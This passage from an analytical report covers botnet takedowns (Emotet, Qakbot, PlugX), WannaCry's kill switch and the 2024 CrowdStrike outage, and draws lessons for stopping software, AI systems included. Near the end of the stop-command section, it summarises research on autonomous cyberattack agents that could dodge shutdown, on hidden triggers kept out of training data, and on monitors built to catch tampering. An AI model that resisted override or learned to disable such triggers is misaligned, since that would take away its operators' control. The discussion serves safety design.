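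The April operation could delete Emotet only from computers that had already received the file, so SearchSecurity overstated the result when it reported that the operation removed all remaining infections worldwide. The other computers probably remained infected, but most were harmless as long as the operators had no server that those computers would contact.

### What stayed on the machines

The police file removed Emotet but not any ransomware or password-stealing programs that Emotet had installed, as the US Justice Department noted when it announced the operation. Krebs on Security warned that owners might have to rebuild infected computers completely. AUSCERT, an Australian response team, said the botnet itself was no longer a threat but everything it had installed was "still a clear and present threat."

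The takedown could not undo the theft of data either. Dutch police found a database of email addresses, usernames and passwords that Emotet had collected, and set up a website where people could check whether their address was in it. Anyone whose password had been stolen still had to change it.

Leaving the other malware alone had a legal advantage, since the police could say they had changed only what the criminals had installed as part of the botnet. It was also safer, because a program that tried to remove everything suspicious from many thousands of unfamiliar computers would eventually have deleted something important. But the other malware included TrickBot, which Emotet had often installed, and Emotet came back through TrickBot.

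### Whether police may run code on other people's computers

The owners of the infected computers had not agreed to run police software, and most didn't know they were running it. Critics in Germany welcomed the result but argued that the federal police had probably exceeded their powers, and called for a legal review. Germany's Constitutional Court had recognized a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems in 2008, and victims keep that right even after their computers have been broken into.

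Other objections are practical. ImmuniWeb, a security company, published a comment warning that a removal program might damage a computer with an unusual configuration. The comment also predicted that hostile governments might start their own cleanup campaigns, which other countries would find hard to tell apart from attacks.

Defenders of the operation can reply that the police did not break into the victims' computers. The Dutch officers told Computable that they only left the update on the servers, and the bots downloaded it. This argument has limited force, since the police knew what the bots would do with the file. A better reply is that the choice was between police code and criminal code, because the operators could already run whatever they liked on these machines. Few owners would have preferred to leave the criminals in control, but whether the police had the legal authority to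 act is a separate question.

In the United States, the FBI relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets a single judge issue a warrant for remote searches of computers in multiple districts. The investigation must concern a particular kind of computer crime, and the computers must have been damaged without authorization and be located in five or more judicial districts. Without the rule, agents might have needed a separate warrant for every district with an infected computer.

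The FBI wasn't sure it needed a warrant for Emotet, since foreign police had put the file on a server overseas. The agent applied for one "out of an abundance of caution," in case a court decided the two countries were running a joint operation.

The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, but doesn't mention deleting or replacing software. The Emotet warrant dealt with this by treating the botnet's encryption keys and server lists as things to seize. The affidavit says that the police file would change both, but doesn't mention that the file would also delete Emotet in April.

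The FBI soon used the rule more directly. In April 2021, the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) sought a warrant to uninstall web shells from Microsoft Exchange email servers. Hackers had left these small programs as back doors, and the department removed hundreds of them without the server owners' consent. By 2024, such operations were common enough that the Congressional Research Service published an overview of the legal tools, *Disrupting Botnets* (2024).

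A 2026 German bill published by the Bundestag would explicitly allow federal police to redirect or block internet traffic and to read, delete and change dangerous data on computer systems. The bill describes these powers as new, which gives some support to those who doubted that the police had them in 2021. Critics say that professional attackers work through other people's devices, so the police would mostly enter the systems of innocent third parties. According to heise online's *Permission for Hackback*, the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, considered this fear unfounded and distinguished retaliation from averting a specific danger.

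interface, a Berlin think tank, wants the police to try the least intrusive measure first. Its example is an order for a "walled garden," in which an internet provider restricts an infected customer's connection, and which it would prefer to secretly entering the victim's computer. Such an order would avoid running police code on private machines. But providers would have to cooperate, and few did much to clean up Conficker.

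Police have continued to alter victims' systems. In June 2026, the Dutch police announced that they and their partners had cleaned 14,971 websites that criminals were using to spread the SocGholish malware.

### Emotet's return

On the evening of November 14, 2021, researchers noticed that TrickBot was making infected computers download an unfamiliar file, which their systems identified as Emotet. They doubted the identification at first, since police had taken the botnet down earlier that year, but after a manual check they were confident enough to publish the finding on cyber.wtf (2021). The file had apparently been compiled shortly before TrickBot began to distribute it.

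Emotet returned about nine and a half months after the police took over the servers and less than seven months after the deletion. TrickBot, which Emotet had previously installed on computers, now installed Emotet. The operators could therefore start again without sending spam emails, on machines whose owners had already failed to notice one infection. The number of Emotet's command servers soon almost doubled, according to IT Pro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed*.

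The new version had different keys, so the ones the police had seized were useless against it. Intel 471 found that it also used one key for encrypting messages and another for checking signatures, whereas the old version had used a single key for both. The operators could have kept the signing key offline this time, though the design alone doesn't show whether they did.

*Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) tracks the attacks that came next, using data from customers of the software company VMware. It counts nine waves of Emotet emails between January and June 2022, and the attackers kept changing how their documents installed the malware. The paper reports a common belief that the Conti ransomware gang had pushed for Emotet's return. While Emotet was gone, other services that distributed malware, such as BazarLoader and IcedID, had taken over some of its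 business. The takedown therefore probably prevented fewer attacks than Emotet would have carried out in those months.

### TrickBot

TrickBot could help in November 2021 because it had survived an earlier takedown. In October 2020, Microsoft used a trademark lawsuit to disrupt TrickBot's servers, and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare unit, attacked the botnet around the same time. TrickBot recovered in about four weeks.

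It did so partly through EmerDNS, a system for internet addresses that keeps its records in a blockchain, a shared database that many people around the world hold full copies of. EmerDNS has no central registry like those that blocked Conficker's addresses, so no company or government can take an address away from its owner. TrickBot's bots could look up an address there and find the operators' new servers even after the authorities had shut down the old ones.

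This was a much simpler solution than Conficker's 50,000 addresses a day, since a single address is enough if nobody can seize it. But it would not have saved Emotet in January 2021, because the police had changed the server lists on the bots themselves, so those bots would not have looked for a backup address. Such an address protects a botnet against server shutdowns, but much less against someone who can send the bots a valid update.

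TrickBot was still a target more than three years later. In May 2024, police in several countries carried out Operation Endgame against the groups behind six types of malware. heise online's *Operation Endgame* lists TrickBot and IcedID among the six. The authorities seized about 100 servers and blocked 1,300 internet addresses, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024).

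### Qakbot

In August 2023, the FBI removed the Qakbot botnet without first seizing its central servers. Qakbot had infected about 700,000 computers, including about 200,000 in the United States, and ransomware gangs paid its operators for access. An affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) describes the FBI's plan.

Like Emotet, Qakbot had three tiers of servers, but its Tier 1 servers were infected computers with an extra module. Each bot had a list of 10 to 20 of them and tried to make contact every one to four minutes. The central servers were outside the United States, but the FBI had gained access to computers the operators used and obtained the botnet's encryption keys.

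The FBI would first use these keys and Qakbot's own commands to instruct every Tier 1 computer to replace its extra module with one the FBI had written. The new module contained a different encryption key, which locked the operators out. The FBI would then instruct the Tier 1 computers to forward all traffic to an FBI server instead of the operators' Tier 2 servers. When ordinary bots checked in, the FBI server would instruct them to download an uninstaller.

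This plan did not depend on a mistake like the Emotet operators' move to the Netherlands, because the FBI could take over the middle of the network from outside. It also involved no three-month wait, though the uninstaller again left other malware in place. The FBI tested both programs extensively beforehand to make sure they would not damage anything else on the computers. The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

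The authorities did not announce any arrests when they took down the Qakbot botnet. In December 2023, less than four months later, Microsoft's researchers found a new version of Qakbot in a small email campaign, but it does not seem to have grown into anything like the old botnet. In May 2025, US prosecutors charged a Russian man with leading the group, and alleged that he and others had kept breaking into companies by different methods after the takedown.

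### The botnets of 2026

In March 2026, German, US and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets, including Aisuru and KimWolf, with more than 3 million devices in all. DW's *Germany* (2026) describes two of the four as among the largest in the world. The operation's success is hard to judge because there seem to be no published figures on how many devices are still infected or how the number of attacks has changed.

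Household devices like the ones in these botnets are hard to clean permanently. A company that learns it has Emotet can call in its IT department, but the owner of an infected camera may never find out. If a cleaned camera still has its factory password, another criminal can take it over the same way.

On June 2, 2026, the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre announced the takedown of an even larger botnet, with at least 17 million infected devices and 200 servers in the country. The NCSC (2026) did not name it or connect it with the March operation. Police seized several of the servers for their investigation, and the hosting company took the botnet offline. The NCSC advised people to install updates and change default passwords but mentioned no attempt to remove the malware from the devices. If the malware is still on them, the operators might regain control from new servers, depending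 on how the bots look for instructions.

### How long takedowns last

TrickBot was back after about four weeks, and Emotet after nine and a half months. Qakbot reappeared in less than four months, though only on a small scale. Comparing these numbers can mislead because they measure the time until a botnet first showed renewed activity, which may come long before it is as dangerous as it used to be. They also leave out any business that moved to rival gangs.

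The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research organization, interviewed current and former officials, industry insiders and legal experts. It found no standard way to measure the effectiveness of these operations but judged that they worked, at least temporarily. Some groups can rebuild their servers quickly and cheaply, but the interruption probably saves many people from becoming victims. That seems right for Emotet, even allowing for attacks by its rivals. Settling the matter would require tracking attacks by all the competing groups before and after a takedown, and Boyarchuk and colleagues tracked only Emotet.

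A gang that loses its infected computers still has its source code, its customers and the knowledge to run a botnet. After the Emotet takedown, the gang could get new infected machines from TrickBot. AI may also help gangs rebuild faster in the future. Arrests remove gang members, who are much harder to replace than rented servers.

Ukrainian police caught two people who had kept Emotet's infrastructure running, but Krebs on Security reported that the core group was widely thought to be in Russia. The day after the takedown was announced, Schaffer pointed out in a news column that many suspects in such cases live in countries that won't help arrest them, and that hackers had often recovered quickly from earlier operations.

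The Dutch police were satisfied with the operation even though they made no arrests themselves. They expected criminals to avoid Dutch servers, and argued from research on other crime that offenders who have to move often commit somewhat fewer offenses overall. This may be true of Emotet as well, but moving away from Dutch servers could also make the next takedown harder. The police got into Emotet's central servers only because the operators had put them in a country where the police were allowed to hack them, and the operators are unlikely to do that again.

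## Built-in stop commands: WannaCry and PlugX

Some malicious software has a built-in way to stop it, so defenders don't have to write their own removal program. In May 2017, a researcher halted most of the WannaCry ransomware attack by registering one web address. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI deleted the spying program PlugX from several thousand US computers, using a command built into the program. Neither mechanism checked who was using it, so criminals could have used either one just as easily.

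### The address that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. Like Conficker, it spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, without anyone having to open a file. It began spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on May 12, 2017. By early afternoon it had hit hospitals across Britain's National Health Service, and some hospitals canceled major operations.

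Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher writing as MalwareTech (2017), describes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* how he ran a copy of WannaCry on a test machine and noticed that it tried to contact a web address nobody owned. He immediately registered the address and pointed it at a sinkhole. This was routine for him, as he had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year to track botnets, and he did not expect this one to stop anything.

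For several hours it was unclear what the registration had done. One of Hutchins's employees read the code and concluded that the registration had set off the encryption, while a researcher at the security company Proofpoint said it had stopped the worm. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm on a test machine while the address was working, and nothing happened. When he blocked the machine from reaching the address and ran the worm again, it encrypted the machine.

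Each copy of WannaCry tried to connect to the address when it started. If the connection failed, the copy encrypted the computer's files and looked for other machines to infect. If the connection succeeded, it quit.

Hutchins thought this was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis, though some people took it for a deliberate kill switch in case the attack went wrong. Researchers often study malware in a sandbox, a closed test system that may answer every request for a web address as if the address existed. An answer from an unregistered address therefore suggests that the program is in a sandbox. Necurs, another piece of malware, checks more carefully by looking up five random addresses and quitting if they all return the same IP address. WannaCry always checked the same web address, so after Hutchins registered it, every copy that could reach it quit as though it were in a sandbox.

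Why WannaCry's creators included the kill switch is still uncertain. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) mentions several theories and points out that researchers register addresses like the kill switch's so often that somebody was bound to register this one.

### What the registration did not do

WannaCry's kill switch did nothing for computers that the worm had already encrypted. Hackaday's *Global Cyber Attack Halted* (2017) noted that those machines still showed demands for Bitcoin after the spread had slowed.

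It also did not protect machines that couldn't reach the address, as Hutchins's test had shown. A company that blocked the address on its network, thinking it belonged to the criminals, would have exposed its computers. Hutchins credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with helping to prevent people from mistaking his sinkholes for criminal servers.

The sinkholes were close to their maximum load that afternoon, partly because Hutchins's team had taken on another very large botnet the week before. If the sinkholes had stopped answering, new copies of WannaCry would have started encrypting files again. WannaCry's copies ran unless they received an answer, so somebody has to keep the address working for as long as any copies remain. Under the authorization schemes for AI chips, by contrast, the chips would stop if an expected message failed to arrive.

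Hutchins warned the next day that the attackers could remove the check and try again. He urged people to install Microsoft's patch, which had by then been released even for Windows XP and other unsupported versions. On May 15, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that checked a different address but had otherwise much the same code. Check Point registered that address too, which stopped the new version, and saw about one connection a second. Registering an address would not have worked if the attackers had removed the check.

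*Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay by Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech), estimates that WannaCry reached between 3 million and 16 million systems but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. That would be about 1% to 7% of the machines it reached, a low share that Hutchins attributes to the kill switch. He says the worm is still spreading, and that anyone who puts an unprotected server online will probably see it attempt an infection. If his 2017 account of the code is right, the copies still spreading must either lack the check or be unable to reach the address.

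### PlugX: a worm without an operator

PlugX lets hackers control other people's computers remotely, and it has been in use for more than 15 years. One version, from about 2020, spreads on USB flash drives. The FBI attributes this version to Mustang Panda, a hacker group that it believes the Chinese government pays.

*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the worm spread through flash drives. Someone who opened an infected drive saw what looked like a link to their files. Clicking it started PlugX and then opened a hidden folder containing the files, so nothing seemed wrong. PlugX copied itself to the computer, and from there to any other flash drive plugged into it. It also copied certain documents onto the drives, which let it carry data out of computers without an internet connection.

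Every copy of this version contacted the same IP address for its orders. On September 21, 2023, Aimé and Meslay, who worked for the French security company Sekoia, found no server running at that address and took it over for $7. According to The Record, they had expected a few thousand victims but received about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, their sinkhole recorded more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries. It recorded 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day, which is probably a better guide to the size of the botnet because many computers change IP addresses.

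PlugX had no way to tell the researchers from its real operators. It encrypted its messages with a two-part key, but one part was the same in every copy, where anyone could read it, and the server supplied the other. Conficker's bots would have rejected orders without the author's signature, but PlugX accepted them from whoever held the server's address, so a criminal could have taken over the whole botnet for $7. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* quotes Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over the server, or could intercept its traffic, could send any command to the infected computers.

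### Deleting PlugX with its own command

PlugX's developers had included a self-delete command, perhaps to cover their tracks. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* describes the steps. PlugX first deletes the files it created and the registry entries that start it with Windows. Windows doesn't normally let a running program delete its own file, so PlugX writes a short script and then stops. The script deletes the program, its folder and finally itself.

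Aimé and Meslay found that a single reply from their server could trigger the command, and that the same reply worked on every infected computer. But the command left flash drives infected, so PlugX could return the next time someone used one. The researchers also worked out how to use six replies to send a program that would remove PlugX from flash drives, but only those plugged in at the time. They considered this very intrusive, because it would move folders and delete data on people's drives.

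Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to every computer that contacted its server. But it worried about the legality of a private company changing computers in more than 170 countries without their owners' consent, so it left the decision to each country's authorities. Aimé and Meslay called this approach "sovereign disinfection."

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that Sekoia took a week to build a website where officials could see the infected networks in their country and choose which to clean. Authorities in 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records, 22 expressed interest in deleting the worm, and ten went ahead, mostly with the self-delete command. The server sent 59,475 deletion messages to 5,539 IP addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Some of those addresses probably belonged to offices with many computers, and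 flash drives may have reinfected some machines.

Sending the command was easy, so the main obstacle was getting permission. In most of the affected countries, nobody gave it.

The FBI obtained its first PlugX warrant in August 2024, under the same rule it had used for Emotet. By then French police had access to the server. The server requested each infected computer's IP address and sent the self-delete command only to those in the United States. The FBI had tested the command beforehand and found that it did not affect other files or programs. The last of nine warrants expired on January 3, 2025, and eleven days later the Justice Department announced that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

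At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to the affidavit. The number cleaned is about 9% of that, but this isn't a success rate because, as with Emotet, the two figures measure different things.

The FBI asked the court to keep the operation secret, arguing that publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. But Aimé and Meslay had already presented the method at a conference that April. The hackers would also have found it hard to change these copies, because they had lost the only address the copies contacted. They could still have released a new version without the self-delete command.

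### Retadup's second life

Police had already used a similar method against Retadup, another worm that spread on USB drives. The security company Avast found a design flaw that let whoever controlled Retadup's command server make the worm delete itself. In 2019, French police replaced the server with one that did this, removing more than 850,000 infections within weeks.

Some copies of Retadup survived. In 2024, unknown people began registering web addresses that its operators had once used and sending those copies new malware. *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company Kaspersky found a 2017 copy of the worm still accepting commands from the revived servers. The new operators might be the original ones or different criminals.

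Attackers have used Retadup to install CoffeeLoader, a program that downloads other malware. CoffeeLoader checks a digital signature before it runs the main code that its server sends. Police who took over that server would therefore find it much harder to use the server for a cleanup unless they also obtained the signing key.

### Who should be able to use a stop command

A good stop command has to work only for authorized people, and it has to keep working after someone has changed the software. Anyone could trigger WannaCry's check or PlugX's self-delete command. That helped the public, because researchers happened to use them first and few people wanted the software to keep running. Such a command would be dangerous in software that people depend on. If anyone could switch off a hospital's AI system, an extortionist could threaten to do so.

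The usual solution is a digital signature like Conficker's, so that each copy obeys only a stop command signed with the maker's secret key. If the key is kept offline, it may take too long to reach in an emergency, and nobody can issue the command if it is lost. A key kept on a working server, like Emotet's, is quicker to use but easier for others to seize.

A signature also doesn't stop someone from editing the software. Anyone who can change a copy can remove the stop command or replace the maker's key with their own. The people behind the second version of WannaCry made Hutchins's registration useless against it just by changing an address.

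Researchers who study AI agents for cyberattacks have encountered the same problem. They expect governments to want agents that can work inside an enemy's network for weeks or months, mostly without contacting their operators, since messages could expose the agents. The operators would need a way to stop an agent that had gone wrong, but the enemy must not be able to use it. Instructing the agent to shut down on request would not be reliable, because the agent would be skilled at getting around security measures. The researchers acknowledge a conflict between requiring the agent to accept a human override and requiring it to resist all tampering.

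One of their suggestions is a hidden trigger known only to the operators. They compare it to the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used piece of free software, where malicious code stayed dormant unless someone used a particular cryptographic key. The operators would have to get the trigger to the agent without revealing who they were. They would also have to keep any description of it out of the agent's training data, or the agent might learn to recognize and disable it.

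They also suggest an automatic self-destruct that would not need an outside message. A separate monitoring program, with more authority than the agent, would shut the agent down if it detected tampering or strange behavior. The monitor could run on different weights from the agent, so an attacker would have to compromise both. The researchers do not think this would guarantee safety, and much of the technology is still untested.

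They want the monitor to shut the agent down when in doubt, because a failed mission would be far less serious than losing control of the agent. But this would give the enemy another way to stop the agent, by making the monitor detect a problem that wasn't there. Hutchins thought WannaCry's check was there to protect the worm from researchers. If he was right, he did much the same thing by accident when he registered one address and set off the check on computers around the world.

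## Authorised updates: the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Outsiders could trigger the stop commands in WannaCry and PlugX, but only CrowdStrike could send updates to its own security software, and its customers had paid for that connection. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty settings file that crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but some customers needed days to get their computers running again. The crash was an accident, but it is good evidence of how fast one company can halt machines through an update channel.

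### What Falcon does

Falcon, the product that failed, is software that companies buy to protect their computers from hackers. Its sensor, a program that runs on each computer, watches for signs of an attack and blocks anything that looks malicious. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the computer's memory and hardware. If a web browser crashes, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

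CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the company's reasons for taking this risk. From the kernel, the sensor can detect every program that starts and every file a program writes or deletes. It also loads early enough during startup to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on the design of Windows, told CIO Dive that software in the kernel can end a malicious process before it does anything. Software outside the kernel can detect the process only afterward, which may be too late.

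Apple had already pushed other companies' software out of the kernel, the core of its Mac operating system. Microsoft had not done the same with Windows. A Microsoft spokesman, quoted in Gergely's *The biggest-ever global outage*, said this was because a 2009 understanding with the European Commission requires the company to give makers of security software the same access to Windows that it has itself. Gergely points out that Microsoft could have moved its own security software out of the kernel too and then closed the kernel to everyone, though rival companies would probably have complained to regulators.

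### Updates that customers could not delay

CrowdStrike changed the software on its customers' machines in two ways. The first was to release new versions of the sensor from time to time. Its own staff ran each new version first, then customers who had volunteered, then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The second kind of update, Rapid Response Content, consisted of settings files describing patterns of behavior for the sensor to look for. These files let CrowdStrike respond to a new kind of attack without releasing a new sensor. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, the company sent out 10 to 12 such updates a day. They went to all customers at once, and customers could not hold them back. A hospital that had deliberately stayed two versions behind would still have received a new settings file at the same time as everyone else.

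CrowdStrike justified the difference by saying that a settings file "is not code or a kernel driver." That is accurate, but settings determine which parts of the existing code run. In July 2024, a new settings file made sensors run a faulty piece of code that they had carried harmlessly for months.

### The 21st input

The faulty file was a new version of Channel File 291, which contained rules for detecting misuse of named pipes. Windows programs use named pipes to exchange data, and malware can use them too. CrowdStrike had added the ability to detect this misuse in version 7.11 of the sensor, released on February 28, 2024.

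Each rule had 21 fields. A field could contain either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything. When a program created a named pipe, the sensor collected information about the event and compared it with the rules. But the sensor's code supplied only 20 pieces of information, so there was nothing to compare with the 21st field.

This mismatch did no harm for almost five months, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific pattern in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20.

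The list held memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. Programmers usually guard against reading past the end of a list with a bounds check, a line of code that compares the requested position with the list's length. The sensor had no such check here, so it read whatever number came after the 20th address and treated it as another address. It did check that the number wasn't zero, which would have meant there was no text to read. The number passed that check but wasn't a valid address, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read from it.

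### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mistake.

| Check | Why it missed the mistake |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on March 5 | The test rule matched any value |
| First four rules sent to customers, in March and April | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
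| Validation program that checked the July file | It assumed the sensor would supply 21 values |

Most of the checks depended on the same untested assumption, although they looked independent. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the decision to release the July file to the March test, trust in the validation program and the successful releases in the spring. Those successes made matters worse by adding to the company's confidence in the file. CrowdStrike did not run each new rule on a working sensor before release. If it had loaded the July file on a single Windows computer, that computer would probably have crashed soon afterward.

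CrowdStrike may also have had a warning. Gergely quotes a software developer who wrote that a CrowdStrike update crashed all of his organization's Linux servers in April 2024, and that the company took weeks to explain that it had not tested the version of Linux the servers ran. This is one person's account from an online forum, and the fault was different from the one in July. But it suggests that someone at CrowdStrike already knew its updates could crash customers' machines.

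Microsoft's certification program could not have caught the mistake either. CrowdStrike submits each new sensor version for testing with the settings files that exist at the time. The July file came out months after the sensor version that first contained the flaw.

### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, which works out to about 109,000 for each minute it was available.

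That was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Most don't run Falcon, since CrowdStrike sells mainly to organizations. Macs and Linux machines with Falcon were safe because the file was only for Windows. Windows machines with a sensor older than version 7.11 were safe too, because they lacked the new feature.

The rest escaped only if they were switched off or disconnected during those 78 minutes, which depended partly on their time zone. CrowdStrike released the file shortly after midnight in New York, when it was early afternoon in Sydney. A release at another hour would have reached a different set of office computers.

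A machine that came online at 05:28 received the good version. But police left their Emotet file in place for computers to collect whenever they next connected. Anyone deliberately stopping software would do the same, and a stop order left in place for a week would probably reach many more machines than CrowdStrike's mistake did.

### Why the correction did not arrive

CrowdStrike could withdraw the faulty file in one step, but this protected only machines that had not yet crashed. A machine with the file on its disk loaded it again at each restart. Because the sensor starts early, the machine often crashed again before it could connect to the internet and download the good version.

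Sometimes an affected machine downloaded the corrected file before it crashed again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart affected machines, and to connect them by cable first because a wired connection comes up faster than Wi-Fi. Some machines needed as many as 15 restarts, according to *CrowdStrike Cyber-Case* (Dumitru, 2026), a teaching case published by the Army Cyber Institute at West Point.

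If restarting failed, someone had to start Windows in recovery mode, find the faulty file, delete it and restart the computer. On a machine with an encrypted disk, they might first need to enter a recovery key. Most employees could not do this, so the work fell to IT departments. One administrator posted a photograph of 120 laptops waiting for repair, out of 2,000 at the same organization. For servers in a data center, technicians could detach the virtual disk, connect it to a working server, delete the file and reattach the disk to the original server.

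Microsoft released a tool that automated part of the repair from a USB stick. But some organizations had set their computers not to start from USB sticks, to keep out intruders, and the tool did not work on those.

Accounts differ on how much of this work people had to do by hand. Dumitru writes that repeated restarts fixed most of the machines, while Gergely writes that staff had to go to every one. CrowdStrike's instructions show that restarting worked at least some of the time, but nobody seems to have published how often.

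On July 22, CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods. The next day, it added the faulty file to a list of known malicious files on its own servers, so that a crashing machine with a good network connection might recover without manual repair. CrowdStrike did this for most customers without asking them, but customers on its two government services had to request it.

### How long recovery took

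By the afternoon of July 24, California time, more than 97% of Windows sensors were online compared with the week before. By July 29, the figure was about 99%, which is within the normal week-to-week variation. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it, but getting back to 99% took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long.

Even these figures probably make the recovery look faster than it was, because they count all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If a third of the sensors had crashed, 97% online would mean that about 9% of those were still down. CrowdStrike's published reports do not give the number of sensors, so the real share is uncertain.

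This large gap between stopping and restoring was not inevitable. In 2025, a faulty policy update disrupted Google's cloud services worldwide. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Google had a built-in "red button" to undo the change. Recovery began in less than an hour and was complete worldwide within a few hours. Google's engineers were repairing the company's own servers, however, while CrowdStrike's customers had millions of separate computers that were unable to stay connected.

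Owning the servers does not guarantee a quick repair, however. In October 2021, a faulty update cut off the servers that direct internet traffic to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The outage became worse because nobody could reach those servers over the network.

CrowdStrike's file crashed Windows, which cut the connection the company needed to send a correction. A deliberate stop order could avoid this by shutting down one program while leaving Windows and the update channel running. A second command might then be enough to restore the program. If the stop order also disabled the update channel, it would be harder for an intruder to undo, or for anyone to undo by mistake, but staff would have to repair the machines by hand if the order turned out to be an error.

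### What it cost

Microsoft pointed out that the number of affected machines was small but that many belonged to companies running critical services. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that, excluding Microsoft, the failure affected a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and cost the group $5.4 billion. Dumitru attributes $1.94 billion of this to health care, $1.15 billion to banking and $0.86 billion to airlines. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and those based outside the United States, so the worldwide cost was presumably higher.

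Airlines canceled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. The cancellation figure probably covers only a short period, since Gergely reports that Delta alone canceled about 5,000 flights in three days.

The most careful measurements are of hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) had built a system to detect ransomware attacks, which regularly checked whether hospitals' internet services responded. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, they report that it detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals immediately after the update. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly relevant to patients, such as systems for viewing medical records and scans or for monitoring a fetus. Most services recovered within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more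 than two days.

The researchers could see only that the services had stopped responding, so some of the failures may have had other causes. The timing suggests that CrowdStrike probably caused most of them. Using one of their two methods, the researchers counted 128 failures on July 19, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. They did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

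### What gave one file such reach

Falcon's customers had agreed in advance to accept whatever settings CrowdStrike sent. This was part of what they paid for, since a new attack can spread faster than an IT department can review an update. The sensors accepted the July file because it came from CrowdStrike through the normal route.

So many organizations had made this agreement with CrowdStrike that one mistake could affect airlines, banks and hospitals on the same morning. Representative Eric Swalwell said at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that the company had 17.7% of the market for software that protects individual computers, more than any competitor (*An Outage Strikes*, 2025). An analysis published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, argues that regulation contributed to this concentration, because many organizations must show that they meet security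 standards and buying a product such as Falcon is easier than redesigning their networks. It suggests that neighboring hospitals might use different software so that they could help one another during a failure, but acknowledges that running more than one set of tools costs more.

The affected machines also all ran Windows and a recent Falcon sensor, so the same missing check crashed them, even though a hospital's computers otherwise have little in common with an airline's. A faulty file for Macs would have left the Windows machines running.

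Finally, CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once. This was the easiest of the four conditions to change, because CrowdStrike could send its next update to a few customers first, whereas customers could not quickly replace their security supplier or their operating system.

### Staged rollout

A staged rollout sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. In Gergely's example, the update goes to 10% of users in New Zealand, then to everyone there, and then around the world in four steps. At each stage, engineers check for crashes and other problems before continuing.

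Since the failure, CrowdStrike has released settings files in stages, as it already did with new versions of the sensor. Its engineers test each file, then send it to a small group of machines and then to larger groups, which the company calls rings. After each step, they wait and collect data from the machines, and they withdraw the file if something goes wrong. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress in September 2024 that the company was now "treating the content updates as code."

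If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. According to USENIX's analysis, such a severe problem usually shows up within minutes, although subtler ones can take hours. Releasing updates in stages leaves customers who receive them later exposed to a new attack for a little longer. This seems a good trade for most customers, since a half-hour delay would have prevented most of the damage in July.

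The same precautions would slow down a deliberate stop. Suppose CrowdStrike wanted to shut down every sensor because hackers had found a way to control them. When the sensors in the first ring stopped reporting, the company's monitoring might mistake this for a bad update and halt the rollout until someone overrode it. A company can keep an emergency route that skips the stages, but a faulty update or an intruder's command sent that way could reach every machine at once, as the July file did.

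Some safeguards work on the customer's machine instead. USENIX's article mentions "crash rejection," a technique that the internet company Akamai adopted about 20 years earlier. A program that crashes after loading new settings goes back to the old ones. Symantec, another security company, crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Swalwell said the company then built a way to return a computer automatically to a working state, released its updates in stages and removed code from the kernel. Either automatic recovery method could also undo a deliberate stop, unless the machine could recognize the order as intentional.

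### Letting customers wait

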